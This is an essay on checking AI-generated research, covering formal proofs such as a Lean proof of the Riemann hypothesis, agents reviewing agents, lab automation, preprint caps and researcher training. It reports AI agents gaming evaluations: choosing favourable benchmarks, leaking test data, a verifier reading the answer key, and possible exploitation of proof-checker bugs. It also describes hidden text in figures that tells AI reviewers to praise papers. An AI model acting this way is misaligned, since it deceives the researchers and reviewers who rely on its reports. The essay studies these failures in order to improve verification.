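Suppose an agent reports that removing repeated passages from a model's training text lowers the model's error by 1%. The simplest check is to run the agent's code again. This takes computing time but hardly any human time, and it shows whether the code produces the reported number. But the second run will repeat any bug in the code, so a careful reviewer also has to read the code or write a new version from the description, which can take days.

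Testing the model on held-out data, which the agent has never seen, shows whether the improvement carries over to new cases. Most of the effort goes into collecting the data. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 4,000 questions. Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse, because agents that keep seeing their scores can start to fit the test.

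Checking a result with a laboratory experiment requires materials, equipment and waiting, and living cells vary so much that one run is rarely conclusive. Getting an expert's opinion takes days, and another expert may disagree. But repeating the work can't show whether a result matters, so expert opinion remains the usual way to judge importance.

A proof assistant's check is unusual because nobody has to repeat it to rule out chance. The hard part used to be translating an argument into a form the software could read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days, in 13 million lines. The line counts exaggerate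 the gain because AI tends to write long proofs; pruning cut another AI-written formalisation from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But formalising a proof clearly takes far less effort than it did, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results.

Ding and colleagues sort the available checks into eight tiers by reliability. Formal verifiers are at the top, followed by software tests and physical measurements, with human judgement, weak signals and a model's own assessment at the bottom. The order would be almost reversed if the checks were ranked by how many kinds of question they can address, because people can form an opinion on anything, while a proof assistant can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises.

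### What a reader can inspect

Within a single project, the evidence is strongest in the middle, where tests can show that code works and a rerun can confirm its output. Researchers need much more judgement to establish that the question is new at the start and that the numbers support the conclusion at the end.

Most published systems give readers only part of what they need to check the results. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. The novelty figure is less reliable, because a second person who classified the systems agreed with the first less often about novelty checks than about released files.

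A novelty check may also miss much of the earlier work. René Bekkers, a social scientist in Amsterdam, tested whether fifteen AI literature-search tools could find 48 known replications in research on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third, and all fifteen together found half, according to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). Charitable giving is one small subject, and others may be easier to search, but an agent that relied on such a tool could easily present a published result as new.

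Nine of the surveyed systems ran a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment feed into the next without a person in between. In seven, the check inside the loop was only a mechanical rerun. Only one had a check that outsiders had validated, and it was built before language models became research agents. A loop without a good check can repeat mistakes many times before a person looks at the results.

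Logs matter because a finished paper doesn't show how many attempts came before it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation in which two AI research systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after the fact. Reviewers could easily miss these faults in the papers, and finding them required the logs and code from the whole workflow.

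### Fewer ideas, fewer false results

The number of ideas a group tests also affects how much it has to check. The group in the earlier example has 100 ideas, of which 5 are true, but this time its experiment can miss a true one. The experiment detects a true effect four times out of five (80% power), and one false idea in twenty looks true by chance (a 5% false-positive rate). If the group tests all 100 ideas, it will get on average 5 × 0.8 = 4 true positives and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 false ones, so fewer than half of its positive results will be correct.

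Now suppose that someone with good taste picks 10 of the ideas, and 3 of these are true.

| | Test all 100 ideas | Test 10 chosen ideas |
|---|---|---|
| True ideas tested | 5 | 3 |
| True positives | 4 | 2.4 |
| False positives | 4.75 | 0.35 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 46% | 87% |
| Positive results to check for each true one | 2.2 | 1.15 |

Choosing well which ideas to test roughly halves the checking needed for each true finding. But the group also ends up with 1.6 fewer true findings, because it never tests two of the true ideas.

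The group could instead test everything and then repeat the experiment for each positive result. Of the 8.75 positives, 3.2 true ones and 0.24 false ones would pass again, so 93% of the results that passed twice would be true. That beats careful choice on both counts, but it takes about 109 experiments instead of 10. The total cost is about $330 at $3 an experiment, and about $3.3 million at $30,000. Repetition also removes only errors due to chance, because a bug or a biased measurement will usually produce the same wrong answer twice.

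Undisclosed attempts make false positives much more common. If an agent analyses each idea in five independent ways and reports whichever looks best, the chance that a false idea passes rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The 95 false ideas then produce about 21 false positives. Even if the agent finds all five true ideas, fewer than one in five of its positive results will be true, and a reader who sees only the best analyses can't tell that the share is so low.

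### A proof of 17 million lines

The strongest case that checking can keep up comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who now works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, without a paper. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

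A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on the Xena blog eight days before the release.

The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This requirement was easy to meet because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition that experts had examined. The code must compile without errors, and dozens of people confirmed that it did. It must also prove the official statement rather than a similar-looking one. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

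The last criterion is that the proof is valid, with no gaps or hidden assumptions. Volunteers exported the proof as plain data, so that no malicious code could interfere, and ran it through several checking programs. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one program took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

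Programs that check proofs can have bugs too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that AI agents had recently become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. A long proof written by AI might conceivably exploit such a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent attempt this unless someone asked it to, but he built a new checker, con-leche, to guard against it. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent and the software that runs it works properly.

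Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, so the same family of models produced the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. The checking is less circular than this suggests because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and independently written checkers also accepted the Riemann proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. The 76,000-line version passed six checkers the next day (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at 500 lines a day would take about 150 working days, compared with more than 130 years for the original.

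### What the certificate leaves to people

A certificate shows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim. In November, OpenAI posted a paper on the fastest possible way to multiply large matrices. Its theorem covers methods that use division, but the accompanying Lean proof covers only methods that don't, as Torres notes. The checked part is correct, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could assume that the proof covered the whole theorem.

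In August, Terence Tao and others opened a registry to make such gaps easier to find. Each entry must include a short, readable file with the formal statement, a separate file with the proof and a description in ordinary language (Tao 2026, *Palomar*). Software checks mechanically that the proof establishes the statement. A language model then judges whether the statement matches the description, though it can be wrong. Tao stresses that neither check amounts to peer review.

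The Riemann proof benefited from a famous statement and a crowd of volunteers, which most results won't have. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. For many of the papers with code, nobody had yet systematically run the tests that Xena recommends. The tests are quick, but checking hundreds of new formal statements takes more expert attention than checking one that was already in the library.

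Understanding a proof takes longer still. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used three AI models to draft a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, relying on the Lean code for the rest. Other mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to write a readable proof and study the new mathematics in it. It is encouraging that the formal proof became 224 times shorter within five days, but a short formal proof may still be hard to follow.

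Some mathematicians think this work belongs to whoever announces the theorem. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says an author should tell the field which steps are new and which are well known, and complains that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 files without proper attribution. A journal would have sent such papers back. Instead, volunteers have taken on the job. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers, which amounts to unpaid work for a company.

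Few people will keep explaining results for long without credit. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities reward a new and compelling explanation much as they have rewarded the proof of an open problem. This would direct more effort to explanation, where it is now scarce. It would also mean judging work by whether an explanation is compelling, which experts will disagree about, instead of whether a proof is correct, which a computer can check.

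### When agents check one another

Most research can't be checked with a proof assistant, but in computational fields agents can rerun each other's code. The largest test of this is described in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues posted on 19 November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and produced 936 studies. Most were experiments on small language models. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, and the rules left coding, debugging and editing to the agents.

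In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents were reliable when they compared numbers with the files behind them. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and audits by agents reproduced every headline claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims.

Reading the code also worked well. In the last week, one laboratory set up a journal with agents as editor and referees. When the referees ran out of credits and stopped, the editor read the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that each paper claimed something its code did not support. One program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent examined its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from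 91.7% to 64.6%.

Referees that saw only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions discussed the limitation. If half of the drafts an editor receives are flawed, an objection from such a referee raises the chance that a draft is flawed from 50% to only 52%. The journal paid $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, less than four cents each, but the reviews are still poor value if they hardly distinguish good papers from bad.

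Some of the criticisms became useful once an agent had tested them. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A person could not have told from the reviews alone which major criticisms would overturn the conclusion.

As authors, the agents were weakest at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. This mistake is more serious when an experiment has low statistical power. In the example of 10 chosen ideas, where the power is 80%, about 8% of the negative results are true effects that the experiment missed. With 20% power, which a very small experiment might have, that share would be 27%. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings,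 and one plot showed thousands of rate-limit errors as a collapse in self-improvement.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers about two points higher for rigour, on a ten-point scale, than human preprints from the same months. That result deserves some suspicion because the models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges that the study tested failed to handle scrambled text sensibly. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

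The evidence on new concepts is stronger because it doesn't depend on those ratings. Among papers on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, 90% of human conference papers introduced a new concept, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Some of the gap must come from comparing human papers that conferences had accepted with unselected work by agents.

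Using more agents doesn't necessarily make checking more reliable. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude, and models from the same family shared blind spots. Torres summarises a separate account of a protein design competition, where a dedicated reviewing agent helped but also shared assumptions with the agents whose work it reviewed. Three reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³) if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they all missed the same errors.

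### Ideas that wait for a laboratory

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads genes between species. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for proposing hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first matched the team's own answer, that the bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts.

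Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents the case as an example of how much time such an agent could save. The case also illustrates how checking can fall behind what agents produce. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. A team without those results would have had five plausible explanations and would still have needed laboratory experiments to choose between them.

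In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of his did. This is promising but slight evidence that the agent chose better. If all five drugs had been equally likely to work, the two that worked would both have been the agent's choices 30% of the time. The company that makes the agent also selected both examples.

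The essay's broader argument is that the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most fields, and it doesn't depend on these cases. The company recommends more public money for experimental facilities and automated laboratories. It also recommends that agents provide confidence estimates, as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold does, so that researchers can decide what to test first. These estimates need testing too. Mo cites research that found errors even in high-confidence AlphaFold predictions, and a study of 74 receptor structures in which a later version got the overall shape right but often misplaced the molecule that binds to the receptor.

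Automated laboratories make experiments faster, but the correction to A-Lab's 2023 paper shows why speed may not be enough. A-Lab's robots mix and bake powders, then measure how each sample scatters X-rays. The laboratory now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The correction came after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the paper's claims.

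The dispute was over which compounds the robots had made. Identifying a compound from an X-ray pattern takes judgement because different structures can produce similar patterns. A wrong identification may misdirect the next experiments.

The results of automated research are easier to check when they are simple quantities. In a 2026 experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, an agent designed more than 36,000 reactions for making proteins without living cells. It cut the cost of producing protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Another laboratory could follow the recipe and measure the yield, which is much easier than determining whether a powder is a new material.

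### Caps on papers and changes to peer review

Scientists already spend some of the time that AI saves them on checking its output, but much of the remaining checking falls to people who had no part in the research. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, screens papers before posting them, and on 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap and said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September.

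Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only 1.1%. At the earlier pace of doubling every two years, submissions would grow by about 2.9% a month. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, or October may have been an ordinary month. Two months of data are too few to tell.

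The argument for a cap is that it makes authors choose which papers to post. An author with ten papers knows better than a moderator which two are worth posting, but has little reason to be selective without a limit. The two researchers behind the swarm experiment, who already face months of reviewing, would need about six months to post their 22 complete drafts if each submitted two a month. The delay would do little harm if they spent it checking the drafts.

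A cap also treats good and bad papers alike. It can delay a productive group that has checked its work, while someone who submits one worthless paper a month never reaches the limit. Authors can avoid the limit by dividing submissions among colleagues or posting elsewhere. OpenAI put its 722 papers in its own public repository, where arXiv's rule doesn't apply. A cap also doesn't make individual papers easier to check.

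Mo proposes changing review so that software checks every paper for consistency and basic statistical errors, people inspect a random sample and anything the software flags, and only claims with serious consequences get a full review. Sampling is a good way to find out whether a batch has a problem. If a fifth of a large batch is flawed, ten papers chosen at random will include at least one flawed paper 89% of the time. But the editor still won't know which of the other papers to reject. Mo would also require authors to keep automatic logs of what their agents did, but accepts that the logs would cost money, add to researchers' paperwork and raise privacy problems when the data are sensitive.

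Mo argues for urgency partly by extrapolating that the gap between research output and people's capacity to check it will grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. That seems far too pessimistic as a general forecast, because it treats the length of task that agents can complete as a measure of how much research they produce, and assumes that the capacity to check stays constant. The Riemann proof shows how quickly that capacity can grow in one field. But human review was a weak safeguard even before agents arrived. In a 2015 project, only 36% of psychology studies gave significant results when other researchers repeated them.

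AI reviewers are the obvious way to increase reviewing capacity, and researchers have been trying them for some time. At the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science (2025), AI systems were both the main authors and the reviewers. On MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that opened in November 2026, an agent can publish only after writing reviews that an editor considers adequate. This rule, which Torres describes, makes the number of reviews grow with the number of papers. It can't ensure that the reviews are good, and agents have already been too generous when reviewing weak papers by other agents.

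Authors have also begun to manipulate AI reviewers. The researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers, with instructions for language models to give a positive assessment. A human reader wouldn't see the text, but a model that processes the figure might follow the instructions.

The results from the 936 agents suggest that journals would gain more by having AI run the authors' code than by asking it to judge the text. Instructions hidden in a figure can't change the number a program produces. The political scientist Carlisle Rainey similarly argues for using agents to check for errors. In one of his examples, a program treated a number as a standard deviation when the author had meant a variance, a mistake that human reviewers routinely miss. But journals can run these checks only when authors supply their code and data. In laboratory science, those files would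 usually contain measurements, not the samples themselves, so rerunning the analysis would not have settled what the A-Lab had made.

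## How to train researchers when agents do the beginner's work

Most people who can judge an agent's research learned how by doing the tasks that agents now do. A doctoral student usually starts with a small part of someone else's project, writes the code, works out why it crashes and takes the results to a supervisor, who points out what is wrong with them. After a few years of this, the student can often tell a bug from a finding and guess which experiments are worth running. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that experienced researchers have rarely taught this judgement directly, and say they know of no tested way to acquire it without those years of work.

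Some supervisors have already stopped giving students these tasks. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who would sometimes ask a student to "run something short for signal" when he had a new idea. He now gets a first answer from Claude Code and a few days of computing. This saves the student's time, but the student misses a chance to see which ideas were promising. According to Zinner, Schwartz gives Claude assignments that a student might once have had, and writes, "I still don't know how to train graduate students".

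Beginners also have more to learn than they used to. In the late twentieth century, the age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Gusev and Bernal Neira think agents are raising the requirements much faster, because newcomers now have to choose directions and judge results from the start, which used to be the group leader's job.

### Three ways to train a beginner

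Supervisors could keep beginners doing some work by hand even when an agent would be faster. Lotz and Wenzel argue that people who have never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one correctly. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives an example from social science. Researchers often estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change over time in places that adopted it with the change in places that didn't. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Students can see when an agent misapplies the test for parallel trends if they have worked through a difficult case by hand, but not if they only know which software to run.

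The case for hand practice is based on the assumption that researchers develop judgement by doing the work, especially by making mistakes and fixing them. It doesn't establish how much practice is enough. Schwartz spent weeks writing code that Claude later replaced with a better algorithm, and he can't say how much those weeks taught him.

Another approach is to teach students directly how to choose questions and check results. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that writing code has become synonymous with graduate work in particle physics and distracts students from physics. It proposes that students spend that time on physical intuition, theory, asking good questions and judging whether to trust a result. They would still have to understand their code, but wouldn't have to write every line.

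This approach assumes that judgement consists of skills a teacher can identify and a student can practise separately. A forum post on AI safety research, *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, accepts that taste takes years to develop but argues that people should deliberately study how the most successful groups think. The main risk is that judgement may be hard to separate from execution. Children still learn arithmetic by hand although nobody needs them to be fast at it, and some research skills may likewise be useful mainly as training.

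Beginners could instead use agents to run many more experiments. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers to let AI write the code, so that they develop better intuitions about how models behave and which research directions are worth pursuing. The assumption is that judgement comes from comparing expectations with outcomes, and that seeing more outcomes matters more than producing them oneself.

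Suppose a beginner working by hand completes 25 experiments a year, a beginner using agents completes 200, and both predict whether each experiment will succeed. If the agents report the wrong outcome one time in five, and the beginner can't tell when, each report gives about (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 as much information about the quality of the predictions as a reliable one would. The 200 reports then give about as much information as 72 reliable results, almost three times the 25 that the beginner working by hand would see.

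That calculation treats the errors as random. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, such as taking a statistically insignificant result as proof of no effect, the beginner may learn it too. The beginner also has to keep making predictions, a step that is easy to skip when results arrive every day.

### Learning a library with and without AI

The most informative experiment on this question is a randomised trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only documentation and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

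The group with AI scored roughly 50%, compared with 65% for the group without it, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The difference in scores was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which fits the argument for practicing by hand.

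Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
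| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it scored highest, so people may not need to write code by hand to learn. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

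The trial measured what people remembered after about half an hour, but research judgement takes years to develop. Knowing a particular library may also matter less when agents can write the code. The result on debugging is more relevant, since finding errors is a large part of checking an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with a chat assistant, because people using agents have less need to stop and think about what to ask.

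### When an agent edits the code

A later experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), did use an agent. In it, 54 computer science students, a few of them doctoral students, built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and tried to add new features without the agent.

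Students who used the agent built a better game in less time but understood it much less well. They did only slightly better when extending it, and worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the more complete code they started from. Most students still preferred the agent. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted every edit automatically tended to understand the game least.

The experiment also shows why supervisors may not notice the problem. With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming at the start built better games. With the agent, novices built games as good as those of experienced students, so a supervisor who saw only the finished work could not have told the two groups apart. The experienced students still understood their code better.

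Evidence from everyday practice is weaker because people decide for themselves whether to use AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they spend less time reading documentation, stepping through code to find bugs and discussing problems with colleagues, which are activities that practice by hand is meant to preserve. They also reported losing track more often of what their code is supposed to do.

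*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI use. Among most users, a practice pattern associated with AI use was correlated with slower improvement, but this wasn't the case among those linked to the teams for two major international contests. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement practice rather than replace it. If so, research programmes could let students use agents freely but occasionally test them without agents.

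### What schools can and can't show

Schools and undergraduates have been studied much more. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched 1,686 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Students often liked learning with AI even when it didn't help them learn more.

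Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more optimistic. Of 75 studies, he counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative results. He advises students to do their own thinking before they consult AI. But in a trial with 2,379 American undergraduates, described in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities, so the tutor may have replaced more effective study.

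These results apply only partly to research training. A school course has known answers, so a teacher can build a tutor that gives hints in the right direction, but researchers have to learn what to do when nobody knows the answer. Walker and colleagues describe lasting gains on follow-up tests, but those tests came three days to a week after the lesson, and the review found no evidence on whether AI can produce long-term gains. The difference between using AI to understand something and using it to get the work done probably does apply to research training, because the experiments with programmers found it too.

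### What doctoral students want to keep

No comparable experiment has followed doctoral students through their training. The largest survey, *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026), covers their attitudes. It uses answers collected in May and June 2025 from 3,785 doctoral students in science, engineering and medicine. More than half used AI in their research daily or weekly.

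The largest group of students, 44%, were comfortable using AI to follow and summarise the literature but much less comfortable using it to write papers, collect and analyse data or design experiments. Another 34% were uncomfortable with all of these uses, and 16% were comfortable with all of them. Many students therefore wanted to keep the tasks that advocates of practice by hand consider most instructive. But the respondents chose to take the survey, and it asked about comfort, not learning. The survey also predates the 2026 agents that can do most of this work. Students who dislike handing over data analysis may still do it if everyone else in their laboratory does.

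### Changes in doctoral training

Gusev and Bernal Neira want graduate programmes to assume that producing results takes little effort, and to teach students to understand a field, choose problems and check claims quickly. Each field would decide which skills students now need to understand but not perfect. Programmes would assess understanding directly, because students can now get results without it. They admit that they don't know how to teach this, and that dropping a skill could remove the practice students need to develop understanding.

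One way to assess understanding is to make students defend work that an agent helped to produce. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) proposes that a student first write a summary of the literature, compare it with an agent's version, and then defend how the sources are represented, the proposed gap in the research and an important assumption about method. The agent would also look for gaps in the student's knowledge and set exercises. This is a proposal without results, but the order is sensible because the student has to write a summary before seeing the agent's.

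Some teachers have begun to give programming students faulty AI code on purpose. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students said the exercise gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing plausible programs. About 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code. The school evidence shows that such impressions are a poor guide to learning. The exercise is still promising because the teacher knows where the errors are and can measure how many each student finds. A doctoral programme could do the same with agent-written papers in which an expert has already found the flaws.

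### How AI safety programmes select and teach

AI safety programmes can change more quickly than universities. The best known is MATS, a fellowship that matches about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors. MATS warns applicants not to expect a structured curriculum or tightly scoped tasks. In its winter 2027 programme, each fellow gets $24,000 for computing, a $19,200 stipend, and free housing and meals. The computing budget lets fellows run many experiments, and their mentors can correct their judgement.

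MATS has unusually good data on whether it chooses the right people. MATS (2026) compared applicants' scores on a standard coding test with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, the scores predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. MATS (2026) recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because mentors rated only the applicants who got in. If most of those applicants had done well on the test, their scores varied too little to predict much. Mentors also tended to rate a fellow similarly on everything, so their ratings may not have reflected coding skill separately.

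For the summer 2026 cohort, many mentors also used a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Mentors ranked 47% of the top-scoring group as people they wanted, compared with 12% of the bottom group. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher taste score than a randomly chosen unranked one 63% of the time. The main application score, which combines research, technical and personal skills, did about as well at 62%, and the two scores were almost unrelated. The taste test therefore measures something the application doesn't, though nobody has yet shown that it predicts good research.

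The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 on the taste test, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. Mentors ranked only three of the 24. Models can evidently pass a written test of taste, so a programme would need to supervise the test or ask applicants to defend their answers. For winter 2027, applicants for experimental research faced one or two central assessments, covering taste as well as technical implementation, before mentors reviewed them.

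Coding agents may make it easier to enter the field but harder to stand out. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses "Iterators", people who develop an existing research agenda through experiments. Employers have wanted them most, but this is starting to change as agents reduce the engineering skill needed. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who said organisations hire very selectively because there are too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. They also said automation was raising the bar for what a person had to contribute. More computing power would not solve the shortage of supervisors, because beginners who run more experiments still need someone to tell them which conclusions are wrong.

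### Whether anyone still hires beginners

A research group with a fixed budget has a reason to stop hiring beginners, because it could pay one experienced person to set the direction and spend the rest on computing. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect many groups to reason this way, although all experienced researchers start as beginners. The group that trains a student bears the cost, and another group may hire the student afterwards. Each group can therefore save money by not training anyone, but if every group does this, there will eventually be no experienced researchers to hire. They therefore argue for funding training as a shared asset instead of leaving it to each group's budget.

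Employment data show junior workers faring worse than senior ones. One study, with data up to September 2025, found a relative decline of about 16% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to language models. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. A study of 62 million workers found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired fewer people, while senior employment kept rising. Osmani's *Earning taste and judgment* cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that postings for junior and standard technology roles have fallen 34% since early 2020, compared with 19% for senior roles and managers.

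None of these figures is about research, and AI is only one possible cause. Companies often cut junior hiring first when business slows, and the comparison with early 2020 includes nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. Companies that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire.

Zinner describes the closest evidence on research, a *Nature* study of 41 million scientific papers. Papers associated with AI had about two junior authors, compared with nearly three on other papers. But junior scientists who adopted AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner, judging by when they first appeared as last author. Most of the papers predate generative AI, and author lists don't record what anyone learned. AI may have helped these scientists develop judgement faster, or they may have become leaders with less judgement.

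### A trial that would separate the three approaches

We can't tell from the existing data which approach works best. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the largest datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did without it. A useful trial would therefore have to test people some time after their training, instead of judging them by what they produced during it.

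A fellowship or doctoral programme could randomly assign beginners to one of the three approaches for six months, with the same topics, hours and time with mentors. Everyone would then take the same tests.

| Training for six months | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Doing experiments by hand | These beginners find the most planted errors in agents' work, including kinds they have not met before |
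| Practising choice and checking on prepared cases | They find as many errors as the group trained by hand, and are better at picking useful experiments |
| Running many experiments with agents | They are best at predicting the results of experiments that nobody has published |

Each beginner would also lead a small project with agents, and experts who didn't know how the beginner had trained would grade the project. Repeating the tests a year later would show whether any advantage lasted. If one group did best at finding errors and another at predicting results, that would be a reason to combine their training methods.

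By the usual formula, a trial with three groups needs about 64 people in each, or 192 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two approaches. Two MATS cohorts would be enough. Shen and Tamkin's trial found a larger difference, 0.74 standard deviations, but differences in research judgement may be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group, or more than four cohorts in all.

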